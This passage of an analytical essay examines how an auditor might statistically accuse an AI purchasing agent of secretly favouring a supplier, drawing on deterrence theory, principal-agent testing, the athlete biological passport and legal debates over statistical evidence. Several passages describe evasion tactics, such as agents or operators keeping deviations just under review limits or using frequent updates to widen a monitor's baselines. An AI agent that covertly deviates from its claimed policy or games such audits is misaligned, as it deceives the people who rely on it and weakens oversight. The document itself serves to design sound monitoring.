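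Setting the threshold this way is also difficult in practice, because nobody knows how many operators a given threshold would deter or chill. Kaplow concedes that the necessary data are hard to get, but he replies that applying the 50 percent rule properly requires much the same information, because the probability that a defendant is guilty also depends on how many people commit harmful and harmless acts.

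### Operators who adapt to the threshold

An operator who knows the threshold can choose how much to deviate. Suppose C pays the operator a rebate for each extra order, and the auditor accuses the agent at a ratio of 99,000. Even if the auditor bets on the right probability, the operator collects about 17 extra rebates over two months before the accusation if the agent uses C with probability 0.03. At 0.015, the operator collects about 53 over two years. Since the smallest deviations take decades to yield their larger totals, an operator with a contract of a few years would do best with a moderate one.

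In Kaplow's model, people commit a harmful act if their gain exceeds the expected sanction, which is the chance of scrutiny times the chance of a sanction times its size. A penalty worth 20 rebates would deter the operator from using a probability of 0.03, but not 0.015. The company could instead make the penalty grow with the estimated number of diverted orders.

### Punishment under noisy observation

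In game theory, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation between people who deal with each other repeatedly. A standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. *Transforming Monitoring Structures with Resilient Encoders* (Le Treust and Lasaulce, 2012) describes two extremes of the repeated game. When the players see nothing of each other's actions, both defect in the only equilibrium, but when they see everything, they can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other for defecting.

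The company and its operator are between these extremes, because the log gives only noisy evidence of the operator's policy. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in a cartel. The members agree to limit production but can't see each other's output, only a market price that also depends on demand. If the price falls below a certain level, they all compete for a while before cooperating again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. The members know this, but they still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise each would have a reason to cheat.

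Suppose the company reviews the purchasing agent every 500 orders and suspends its operator if C received too many. Using C with probability 0.03 earns the operator ten extra rebates per review on average. To make this unprofitable, the suspension has to cost the operator more than ten rebates divided by the increase in the risk of suspension:

| Suspend if C receives at least | Honest operator suspended | Deviating operator suspended | Loss needed for deterrence |
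|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order | 99% | nearly 100% | 1,520 rebates |
| 10 orders | 3% | 93% | 11 rebates |
| 14 orders | 0.06% | 64% | 16 rebates |
| 20 orders | 0.00003% | 12% | 82 rebates |

If a suspension costs 20 rebates, a limit of 10 or 14 is enough to keep the operator honest. Any operator the company suspends will then be an honest one, and this will happen about once every three years under the limit of 10 and once every 150 years under the limit of 14. Pardoning these operators because they are probably honest would remove the deterrent.

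With a limit of 20, the company almost never suspends an honest operator, but cooperation breaks down unless a suspension costs at least 82 rebates. A limit of one order also fails because it is so strict that the company suspends almost everyone, which leaves the operator little to gain from being honest.

In 1985, the economist Roy Radner showed how longer reviews can help. His review strategies judge an agent by its total results over many periods, punish it for a while if the results are too poor, and then start a new review. Over 5,000 orders, an honest purchasing agent sends C an average of 50 and a deviating one 150, so a limit of 100 almost never gives the wrong result. An operator could still watch the count and stop at 99, which would bring 49 extra rebates, but doing the same across ten reviews of 500 orders with a limit of 14 would bring about 80. Long reviews delay punishment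 by almost a year in this example, so they work best with patient operators. Radner showed that if both sides care enough about the future, they can do almost as well as with perfect observation.

### Principal-agent hypothesis testing

Statisticians have recently begun to design tests for people who respond to incentives. In their standard example, a regulator (the principal) decides whether a drug company (the agent) may sell a new drug. Only the company knows whether the drug is likely to work.

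*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces this approach to a 2016 paper by Tetenov, who tied the threshold to the cost of a trial and the benefit of approval. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a worthless drug with a 5 percent chance of approval brings in $50 million on average. Such trials stop being profitable only if the regulator reduces that chance to 1 percent or less. Tetenov assumed that companies care only about average profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies what happens when they also care about risk.

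Ramdas and Wang note that a company that gets a worthless drug approved by luck can earn as much as the market allows, however weak its evidence. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) proposes making the reward proportional to an e-value. If a trial costs $1,000 and the company receives at most $1,000 times the e-value, a worthless drug can't make a profit on average. The incentive to run the trial then determines the standard of evidence, so the regulator doesn't need to choose an arbitrary error rate.

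*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to evidence that accumulates over time, when the company can stop whenever it likes. If the regulator pays at the end, the contract deters companies with worthless drugs exactly when the reward divided by the entry fee is an e-process. The regulator can also pay in stages. For example, with a fee of $1,000, it could pay $5,000 when the evidence first reaches 10 and another $50,000 when it reaches 100. If the drug is worthless, Ville's inequality implies that each payment costs the regulator at most $500 on average, so the average total is at most the fee.

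A company could use such a contract to reward operators for evidence that their agents don't favour C. This reverses the burden of proof, since an operator with an inconclusive log gets no reward but faces no accusation.

Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, apply similar ideas to providers that might secretly use a cheaper model. They first show that two simple payment schemes fail when the client can leave at any time:

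- If the client pays for each successful task and leaves after the first success, the provider gets one payment whichever model it uses. In data from a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 cost about 3.4 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but succeeded only 1.2 times as often, so the cheaper model would be more profitable.
- If the client pays only when every task succeeds and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model.

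Their contract instead bases payment on the likelihood ratio between the cheaper model and the promised one when the client leaves. The version with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed amount if the ratio is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. The amount must be larger if the cheaper model saves the provider more money or is harder to tell apart from the promised one.

A threshold of 1 would be far too low for a public accusation, and under this contract it also gives an honest provider no guarantee of payment. Raising it to 20 limits an honest provider's risk of going unpaid to 5 percent, but the client then has to offer a larger payment. The contract also assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to impose these terms, which are far from those in current contracts. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reviewed the terms of six language-model providers and found that none guarantees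 that a particular model will stay the same. Customers have the right to leave, but there may be no fixed policy for them to enforce.

### Graded responses

Courts usually have to choose between two verdicts, a practice that *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?* (2010) questions. A company has more options, since it can audit the purchasing agent more closely, restrict its permissions or exclude it. These responses would harm an honest agent by different amounts, so each has its own threshold.

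Suppose that failing to audit a deviating agent more closely is 20 times as bad as auditing an honest one unnecessarily. Suppose also that requiring human approval for every order to C is three times as bad if the agent is honest as failing to require it if the agent deviates. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the cost rule gives:

| Response | Probability of deviation needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Average orders for a deviating agent |
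|---|---|---|---|
| Closer auditing | 4.8% | 50 | 300 |
| Human approval for orders to C | 75% | 3,000 | 610 |
| Exclusion | 99% | 99,000 | 870 |

The company can therefore start protecting itself long before it can justify excluding the agent. In the fleet of 10,000 agents, up to about 200 honest ones would face closer auditing at some point, but at most three or four would need human approval, and the chance of excluding even one honest agent would be at most about 10 percent.

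Closer auditing is also worthwhile only if it could change the decision. Kaplow notes that for interim decisions, such as whether to audit more closely, the ratio needed can depend on the evidence, so a case with a higher ratio may deserve less attention than one with a lower ratio. For example, an agent with a ratio of 60 may not be worth auditing more closely if it rarely places the kind of order that could reveal a deviation, while one with a ratio of 40 may be worth it if a few test orders could settle the question.

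The low threshold for closer auditing also depends on keeping the audit confidential. If customers hear about it and stop using the agent, an honest operator suffers almost as much as from an accusation, so the company should require nearly as much evidence before starting the audit.

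## The athlete biological passport as a working precedent

Sports authorities already accuse people on the basis of improbable measurements. The athlete biological passport is a record of an athlete's blood and urine values over several years, and anti-doping organisations can use it to charge an athlete without finding a banned substance. According to *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, the passport has led to findings of more than 180 rule violations since its introduction in 2009.

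Ordinary drug tests look for the drug itself. *The Athlete Biological Passport* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011) explains that this works badly for substances the body also makes, such as erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Synthetic EPO can leave the body quickly, but its effect on the blood lasts much longer.

ITA's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026), a guide from the International Testing Agency, lists three modules. One uses blood samples to look for EPO and transfusions, another uses urine and blood to look for steroids, and the third looks for growth hormone. The main blood markers are the concentration of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the OFF-score, for which *Altitude and Erythropoietin* gives the formula:

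OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(percentage of young red cells)

EPO raises the share of young red cells, and the share falls when the athlete stops taking it. A high score therefore suggests that the athlete has plenty of haemoglobin but is making few new cells.

The main steroid marker in urine is the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related substance that doesn't increase when someone takes testosterone. In 1983, the International Olympic Committee treated any ratio above 6 as a sign of doping. Researchers later found that some people naturally have high ratios, so a fixed limit could lead to false accusations.

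### From population limits to individual limits

The passport's adaptive model compares each athlete's results with their own earlier ones. It starts with limits based on the population and adjusts them after every sample. *Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers* (2007) applied the model to the testosterone ratio.

Suppose athletes' haemoglobin averages 148 grams per litre. The variance between athletes is 57, and the variance between samples from the same athlete is 28. Since 57 is about twice 28, the model gives each of the athlete's own values about twice as much weight as the population average. After n samples:

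expected next value = (148 + 2 × sum of the athlete's values) / (1 + 2n)

variance of the next value = 28 + 57 / (1 + 2n)

The limits are 2.58 standard deviations above and below the expected value, a range that should contain 99 percent of an undoped athlete's values. For an athlete whose first two values are 134 and 142, and whose first ten average 140, they move as follows:

| Samples so far | Expected next value | Limits | Width |
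|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 124–172 | 48 |
| 1 | 139 | 121–156 | 35 |
| 2 | 140 | 124–156 | 32 |
| 10 | 140 | 126–155 | 29 |

A value of 160 would be normal in this athlete's first sample but abnormal in the second. Sottas and colleagues show a similar change for a real cyclist, whose limits moved from 124–172 to 121–150 over nine tests. His profile contained many abnormalities, and he was later convicted of doping with a form of EPO.

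The passport's model predicts only what an undoped athlete's values should look like. Like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test of an agent's actions, it has no alternative hypothesis, so it can't be used to test whether doping would explain an abnormal value any better. If an athlete dopes steadily from the first sample, the model's limits for that athlete settle around the doped values.

The passport also checks each marker separately, so it could miss a case where two steroid markers that normally rise together move in opposite directions without either crossing its own limit. Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues (2025) propose a version that models several markers jointly, and Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport*, propose a combined score for abnormal steroid profiles.

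### The threshold for a flag

Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA) first guidelines, from 2009, a value was abnormal only if it fell outside a 99.9 percent range. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management (ISRM)* uses 99 percent, so about one sample in 100 from an undoped athlete is flagged on any given marker. WADA's comparison of the 2023 and 2027 versions shows that the 2023 version already used 99 percent for single values but kept 99.9 percent for unusual sequences. Under the 2027 rules, an unusual sequence no longer counts as a flag, but the staff who manage the passport must consider sending it to an expert.

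These rates add up over a career. At a 99 percent threshold, an undoped athlete who gives 51 samples has about a 40 percent chance of at least one flag on a single marker. Raising the threshold to 99.9 percent lowers that chance to about 5 percent. WADA can tolerate these false flags because a flag only starts a review. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP) Explained* tells athletes that "there is no such thing as 'failing the ABP'".

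### Expert review and the athlete's explanation

Under the 2027 standard, a case goes through these steps:

1. The passport's managers send the flagged profile to an expert without the athlete's name.
2. The expert considers how well doping, normal physiology and illness would explain the profile, and calls it "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition".
3. If the answer is "likely doping", two more experts review the profile without knowing the first expert's opinion.
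4. If all three say "likely doping" on the same data, they examine the full documentation and write a joint report.
5. If they still agree, the anti-doping organisation gives the athlete the report and asks for an explanation.
6. The experts reassess the case in light of the explanation. If they remain unanimous, the organisation charges the athlete.

If the experts disagree at any stage, the managers recommend further tests or investigation. The organisation can still combine the passport with other evidence to bring a case.

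WADA bases the expert's opinion on the relative likelihoods of doping and an innocent cause, and uses the term "likelihood ratio", but gives no number. For "likely doping", doping must be "highly likely" and an innocent cause "unlikely", or doping "likely" and an innocent cause "highly unlikely". These phrases describe the probability of doping given the profile, so two experts who agree on the strength of the evidence could still reach different verdicts if they disagree about how common doping is.

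Unanimity also protects athletes less than it seems to, because the three experts see the same data and may share the same assumptions. Suppose each expert would wrongly say "likely doping" for one in ten innocent athletes with flagged profiles. All three would be wrong about only one in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but about one in ten if they always made the same mistakes.

### Missed doping and false flags

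An early validation study tested the adaptive model on 178 blood samples from men receiving EPO. At a specificity of 99.9 percent, a population limit on haemoglobin flagged three samples, while the model, which sets limits for each individual, flagged up to about eleven times as many. Most of the samples still passed under the adaptive model.

Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) tested whether athletes could avoid detection by taking small, frequent doses of EPO in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*. They gave ten men who trained regularly two injections a week for up to 12 weeks, gradually raising the dose to keep the production of young red cells steady. The men's total haemoglobin rose by about 10 percent, equivalent to roughly two bags of transfused blood. The researchers ran the passport software on samples taken every four weeks, because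 more frequent sampling could have caused the passport's limits to rise along with the men's values.

The software flagged none of the men while they were receiving EPO. The only flag came from a sample taken before the first injection, and an error in the measuring equipment may have contributed to it. With only ten subjects, these results are compatible with a detection rate of up to about 26 percent. The researchers took no samples after the injections ended, when they expected the OFF-score to rise and probably set off a flag.

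Two of the men had sequences at 99.88 and 99.87 percent, just below the 99.9 percent threshold. The later threshold of 99 percent for single values might have caught some of the others, but these two sequences would still have passed under the 2023 rules.

A later trial, *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, found a sensitivity of 91.3 percent. Its researchers couldn't get WADA's software, so they built their own version with 99.7 percent limits. They also took their population values from the trial's own subjects, who were probably more alike than athletes in general. That similarity would make the initial limits narrower. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the official passport catches nine in ten athletes who microdose.

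Innocent causes can also change an athlete's blood. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* reviews many of them and still considers the passport "rather robust". *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* argues that one banned athlete is innocent. Two of his 43 haemoglobin values fell outside his individual limits, one of them after a legal blood donation, but all 43 were within the normal range for the population. An undoped athlete with 43 samples has about a 35 percent chance of at least one value outside his limits, so the other value is weak evidence of doping. However, his percentage of young red cells also fell outside his limits twice, and experts judge the whole profile.

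### Appeals to the Court of Arbitration for Sport

Athletes can challenge a passport finding before a tribunal, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). The required standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction", which has no fixed numerical value. CAS (2010) places it above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt, and takes into account the seriousness of the allegation.

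The Italian cyclist Franco Pellizotti disputed the statistics in an early case. At his first hearing, in 2010, the haematologist Giancarlo Isacchi testified that there was "not a significant probability" of a violation, according to Cycling Weekly's *Pellizotti's biological passport lacked certainty, says expert*. The Italian tribunal cleared Pellizotti, but CAS then found him guilty, as ESPN's *Franco Pellizotti found guilty of doping* reports. The same type of evidence therefore convinced one panel and not another.

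The tennis player Simona Halep's case had the opposite outcome. According to CAS (2024), the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) brought two charges against her. One concerned roxadustat, a banned anaemia drug found in her urine at the 2022 US Open. The other rested on her passport, particularly a blood sample from 22 September 2022. The passport contained 51 valid samples, according to the National Law Review. Rothenberg's *How Simona Halep Won Big at CAS* reports that three experts had unanimously concluded "likely doping" by February 2023. ITIA reports that the first tribunal was "comfortably satisfied" with the passport evidence. The tribunal banned Halep for four years for the two charges together.

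In March 2024, CAS reduced the ban to nine months and dismissed the passport charge. According to the statement quoted in Sky Sports' *Simona Halep two time Grand Slam champion set for return*, CAS considered a private blood test that the first tribunal had declined to take into account. The test was taken on 9 September, before an operation. Halep had also announced that she wouldn't compete again that year. The panel found that the test and the announcement made the alleged doping scenarios less plausible, and it was "not comfortably satisfied" that she had doped.

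An athlete with no competition ahead has less reason to dope, so her competition schedule is relevant as well as her blood values. Yet under the 2027 standard, experts are not to make assumptions about the details of a doping scenario, because doping "is not always logical". That is sensible if it stops an expert from clearing an athlete just because one scenario doesn't fit her profile. But the probability of a profile under doping is an average over possible scenarios, like the purchasing auditor's average over possible deviations, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each scenario.

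### Applying the passport to AI agents

Unlike the purchasing agent, an athlete has no claimed policy, and nobody can state the athlete's natural haemoglobin level in advance. The agent's operator can publish its probability of choosing supplier C, and the auditor can check that figure by running a copy of the agent many times. A baseline learned from the agent's own log can show only whether the agent has changed, not whether it has always followed its claimed policy.

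Individual baselines are still useful when the claim is too vague to test, though an agent's baseline takes longer to learn than an athlete's. Ten blood samples narrow an athlete's limits considerably, but after 1,000 orders the auditor's estimate of a probability of 0.01 would still typically be off by about 0.003. If the agents are identical copies of one model with the same instructions, individual baselines add nothing, because the passport uses them only to allow for differences between athletes.

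Updates are a bigger problem. Sottas and colleagues expect blood markers to remain useful for decades because human biology changes slowly, but a software update can change an agent's probabilities overnight and make a baseline learned from its earlier orders unreliable. If the auditor starts a new passport after each update, an operator who updates the agent weekly can keep the limits wide indefinitely.

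If the operator publishes the new claimed probabilities before an update, the auditor can continue the running ratio with them from the day of the update instead of starting again.

The passport's two stages would work well for the purchasing agent, but its threshold would flag honest behavior too often. An athlete may give about ten samples a year, while the agent places 5,200 orders. If each order from an honest agent had a 0.01 probability of being flagged, there would be about 52 false flags a year. It would be better to start the review when the running likelihood ratio reaches a moderate level, such as the 50 that justified closer auditing.

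Blind review is also worth copying. The auditor can replace the names of the operator and suppliers with codes, so a reviewer's opinion of a company doesn't affect the result. Reviewers can then look for bugs, updates or faulty price feeds that might explain the log.

An operator's explanation is easier to check than an athlete's. If an operator blames a faulty price feed, the auditor can run the agent with the correct prices and see whether it still favours C, whereas nobody can repeat an athlete's past year without the altitude or illness the athlete blames. The operator may also offer private records, as Halep did, but could leave out unfavourable ones. The auditor should therefore give such records much more weight if they belong to a hash chain that predates the dispute.

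WADA also gives an acquitted athlete a new passport, and experts see the old data only if they unanimously reach "likely doping" from the new data. An AI auditor could do the same after withdrawing an accusation, but restarting the ratio at 1 gives an honest agent another chance of being falsely accused. To keep the lifetime risk at 0.001, the auditor would have to plan for a second test from the start, for example by using a threshold of 2,000 for both tests.

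## Whether statistical evidence alone can justify an accusation

A likelihood ratio of 99,000 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000 make it about 99 percent likely that the purchasing agent deviated. Courts often refuse to find against a defendant on statistics alone, even when the statistics make guilt or liability just as probable. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the courts are right, and the answer affects whether a log can justify an accusation on its own.

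### The gatecrashers and the blue bus

L. Jonathan Cohen posed the problem in 1977 with an example about gatecrashers. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium event bought tickets. All we know about John is that he was there. He is 99 percent likely to be a gatecrasher, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. If that evidence were enough to convict John, it would also be enough to convict everyone else in the stadium, including the ten who bought tickets.

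The blue bus case comes from a real lawsuit, which Martin Smith describes in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car and drove on. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street, and lost. The appeal court said the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her somewhat, but this was not enough. In the usual textbook version, the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area and there are no witnesses. A court would normally reject this evidence but would accept testimony from an eyewitness who identifies a Blue Bus and is right 70 percent of the time.

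Civil courts are supposed to find for the plaintiff when the claim is more likely true than false. By that standard, the market share and the eyewitness are equally good evidence. Either the law requires something besides probability, or courts are wrong to treat the two differently.

### Thomson's causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines two men who independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. Thomson thinks it would be unjust to convict Tice of murder, even though the pellet was his with a probability of 95 percent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

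1. A guilty verdict brings a penalty on someone, so it must not be mere luck if the verdict is true.
2. It is mere luck unless the jury's evidence guarantees that the defendant is guilty.
3. Evidence can guarantee this only through a suitable causal connection with the defendant's guilt.
4. Tice's share of the pellets has no such connection with the fact that one of his was fatal.

She illustrates the possible connections with a taxi accident in a town where 60 percent of cabs belong to Red Cab. If a witness saw a red cab, the cab's colour caused the testimony. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party could have caused the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, his drunkenness could explain both crashes.

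Thomson does not object to statistical evidence as such. Suppose an applicant claims that an employer rejected him because of his race, and shows that the racial makeup of its workforce differs widely from the local population's. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so Thomson counts the figures as individual evidence.

Smith objects that a court can reasonably rely on a witness who turns out to be lying, and in that case the accident did not cause the testimony. Thomson can reply that jurors need only be sure enough that a guarantee exists, which in a civil case means thinking it more likely than not. But her test then depends on probability. A court that relies on a witness who is right 70 percent of the time will be wrong as often as one that relies on a 70 percent market share, and it's not obvious why a defendant should prefer the first court.

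### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues start with a lottery in which you hold a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. After the draw, you don't know that you have lost if the odds are your only evidence. You do know once you read a different winning number in a newspaper, even if the possibility of a misprint means there is still a one in a million chance that you won.

They explain the difference in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you would most probably not have held it had it been false. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have reported it, but the odds would have been the same. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably have said something else, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses.

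Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should value knowledge for its own sake. When choosing a legal system for one's children, they would prefer one that convicts fewer innocent people to one whose courts convict only people they know to be guilty. They conclude that sensitivity needs a practical justification, and they find one in incentives, adapting an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If 98 percent of spectators gatecrash and courts convict on that figure, a spectator will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no legal incentive to buy one.

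In Smith's counterexample, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one has paid. Suppose Joe, one of the 100, stole his on impulse when he saw the looting and would otherwise have gone home without one. The evidence against him is sensitive, because if he hadn't stolen a television he wouldn't have been carrying one. It still seems wrong to convict him on that evidence. Conversely, an eyewitness with a secret grudge might have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can reasonably accept it.

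In both cases, sensitivity depends on facts that the court doesn't have. Enoch and colleagues reply that testimony fails their test only when it is bad, while even good statistical evidence fails it. Joe's case is a problem for that reply too. Enoch and Spectre (2019) later clarify the account and answer further counterexamples in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

### Normic support and DNA matches

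Smith proposes a different requirement, which he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the evidence being true and the claim false would need more explanation than both being true. If an eyewitness says she saw a Blue Bus but the bus belonged to another company, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the only evidence is that 90 percent of buses are blue, the bus could simply have been one of the others. Similarly, ticket 72 winning a lottery with 100 tickets needs no special explanation.

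Smith suggests that courts should require normic support as well as a high enough probability. Courts can check his standard from the evidence alone, without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty, which is an advantage over sensitivity.

DNA evidence poses a problem for Smith's standard, however. In a cold hit, police run a crime-scene sample through a database and match it to someone with no other known link to the crime. That person could be innocent and match by chance, so the standard would block a conviction on the match alone. Some courts have convicted people on little more than such a match. Smith leaves open whether to reject those convictions or his standard.

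Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if cold hits fail the standard, virtually no other evidence used at trial can meet it. A fingerprint could also match by chance, and an honest witness could have seen a stranger who happens to look like the defendant.

The other accounts are more favorable to DNA evidence. Enoch and colleagues consider it sensitive, since the police would probably not have found the defendant's DNA at the scene if he hadn't committed the crime. It also leaves incentives intact, because criminals can seldom predict whose DNA will match.

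One of Thomson's examples closely resembles DNA evidence, though she doesn't discuss DNA. A witness sees a killer with four unusual features, a combination found in only one man in ten million. In a world of a billion men, 100 have all four, so a defendant who has them is guilty with a probability of only 1 percent. If the killer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, and only one living man is like that, Thomson thinks the testimony becomes individual evidence against him. On this view, a match can count as individual evidence if it is rare enough.

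### Moss's knowledge account

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge, though the knowledge can itself be about probabilities. In a civil case, for example, jurors must know that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. Her explanation of the blue bus case has four steps:

1. A finding of liability requires knowledge of this kind.
2. Jurors have this knowledge only if their evidence rules out the possibilities they ought to consider.
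3. When judging people, jurors morally ought to consider that a defendant may be an exception to a statistical generalisation.
4. Statistics about a group can't rule that out.

Moss calls the moral requirement in the third step the rule of consideration. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that her account depends crucially on this rule and that we should reject the account. Jurors could also consider that an eyewitness may be one of the 30 percent who are mistaken, so Moss has to explain why they may ignore that possibility but not the other.

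*Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, by the same team that proposed the sensitivity account, raises a broader objection to theories like this under the name "knowledge-fetishism". If a court could convict fewer innocent people by relying on statistics, it would be strange to refuse because the resulting verdicts weren't knowledge.

### The probabilist reply

Legal probabilists think standards of proof are just probability thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this a minority view among legal scholars. Hedden and Colyvan (2019) defend it against various objections in *Legal Probabilism*. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that caring about knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics.

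The basic argument for convicting on statistical evidence alone is that a wrongful conviction does an innocent person the same harm whether it came from a mistaken witness or a misleading statistic. If two pieces of evidence make guilt equally probable, convicting on either produces the same share of wrongful convictions. Convicting all 1,000 spectators in the gatecrasher case would punish ten innocent people, and 1,000 convictions that each rested on a 99 percent reliable witness would punish about as many, though the errors would be harder to see.

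Probabilists still have to explain why almost everyone hesitates. One possibility is that the true probability is lower than the statistic suggests. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) notes that the legal scholar David Kaye discounts the gatecrasher figures. One reason to discount them is that a plaintiff usually has access to other evidence. If the organisers could have checked John's ticket and didn't, or did and won't say what they found, the court has reason to doubt their claim.

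Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just probabilities*, keeps the probability threshold but combines Thomson's causal analysis with formal methods of causal inference. He concludes that statistics alone are not enough to work out the relevant probability. Others think that hesitating to rely on statistics alone is mistaken, at least in some cases. Lewis Ross rejects blanket criticism of bare statistics and asks readers to reconsider their reaction to the blue bus case. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further and argues that statistics should be able to suffice in both civil and criminal cases.

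Probabilists have the stronger argument about accuracy, but they have no easy answer on incentives. A court that convicts everyone in the stadium may be right 99 percent of the time and still leave nobody with a reason to buy a ticket next year, because people who paid are convicted too. A probabilist can accept this as a good reason to exclude the evidence while denying that the evidence is weak.

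### Three kinds of evidence against an agent

Suppose an auditor has one of three kinds of evidence against the purchasing agent. In the first, 99 percent of the agents from its vendor favour supplier C, but nobody has examined this agent's log. In the second, the agent's own log has a likelihood ratio of 99,000, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. In the third, the log shows a payment to a supplier that the agent's policy rules out entirely.

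| Requirement | Most agents from its vendor deviate | Its own log is very improbable | It took a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Fails, unless they share a cause | Passes | Passes |
| Sensitivity | Fails | Passes, in a probabilistic form | Passes |
| Normic support | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |
| Knowledge | Fails, if the rule of consideration covers agents | Disputable | Passes |
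| High probability | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The vendor's record is group evidence, like John's presence in the stadium. It would be a different kind of evidence if the vendor had installed the same instruction to favour C in all its agents. That instruction would explain both the other agents' behaviour and this one's, as the intention to discriminate did in Thomson's employment case. The auditor therefore needs to know why the other agents deviate, as well as how many do.

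The log is evidence about this particular agent. If the agent really uses C with probability 0.03, that probability caused the extra orders in its log. The evidence is statistical only in that the pattern takes many orders to see.

The log also passes a probabilistic form of sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues ask whether the accuser would most probably have reached a different conclusion if the accusation were false. If the test accuses at a ratio of 99,000, an agent that followed its claimed policy would reach that threshold with probability at most 1 in 99,000. This false-accusation rate measures how insensitive the test is. The auditor can calculate it without knowing whether this agent is honest, so Smith's complaint about missing facts doesn't apply. The calculation does depend on an accurate copy of the claimed policy and on a method fixed before the auditor saw the log.

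When deviation is rare enough, a log can pass the sensitivity test although the agent is probably honest. An accuser who overlooks this commits the prosecutor's fallacy. A log can also fail the test even when deviation is very likely. If 90 percent of a vendor's agents deviate, a likelihood ratio of only 11 makes the audited agent 99 percent likely to be deviating, but most of the case against it comes from the other agents' behavior. If the auditor accuses at that ratio, an honest agent may have a 9 percent chance of being accused.

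Normic support is harder to obtain from a log. An honest agent can reach a ratio of 99,000 without anything having gone wrong. It drew its suppliers with the claimed probabilities and C came up unusually often, which needs no more explanation than ticket 72 winning the lottery. The cases differ in that some ticket has to win, whereas no honest agent has to have such a log. This difference doesn't seem to matter for Smith, who thinks DNA cold hits fail to provide normic support even though nobody has to match a sample by chance.

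For an auditor who has only the log, Smith's standard in effect forbids ever accusing an honest agent, so only an action with zero probability under the claimed policy can support an accusation, however long the log is. This makes Di Bello's objection more pressing. Most people would say that ten years of orders sent only to C need an explanation, but they would then be treating extreme improbability as a reason to require one, which Smith's lottery example was meant to rule out.

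On Moss's account, the accusation depends on whether the accuser ought to consider that the agent was merely unlucky. At a ratio of 20 the accuser clearly should, and at 10^19 it seems excessive, but the rule of consideration doesn't specify a cutoff between them. A forbidden payment avoids this problem because an honest agent could not have made it by chance. The accuser only has to rule out a forged or faulty log.

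### Punishing people and suspending software

Many of these objections concern what a court owes to a person. Thomson worries about imposing a penalty unjustly, and Moss's rule is about judging people. A company that suspends a purchasing agent while it investigates punishes nobody. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can justify avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a poor record, and say that using statistics to take precautions against harm may not arouse suspicion. By the same reasoning, a company could suspend an agent because most other agents from the same vendor deviate from their claimed policies.

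The suspension still costs the operator money. If every agent from that vendor stays suspended regardless of its log, operators gain nothing by configuring theirs honestly. The company can largely avoid this problem by reinstating any agent that passes an individual audit. Operators can also choose another vendor, which may be a good thing if 99 percent of that vendor's agents deviate.

Fining the operator is different, even when the operator is a company. People are reluctant to hold the Blue Bus Company liable on the basis of its market share, even though it is a company too. The incentive argument fully applies here, because an operator that expects a fine regardless of its conduct might as well take the rebates from C. Relying on the log avoids this problem, since an honest operator would very rarely be fined.

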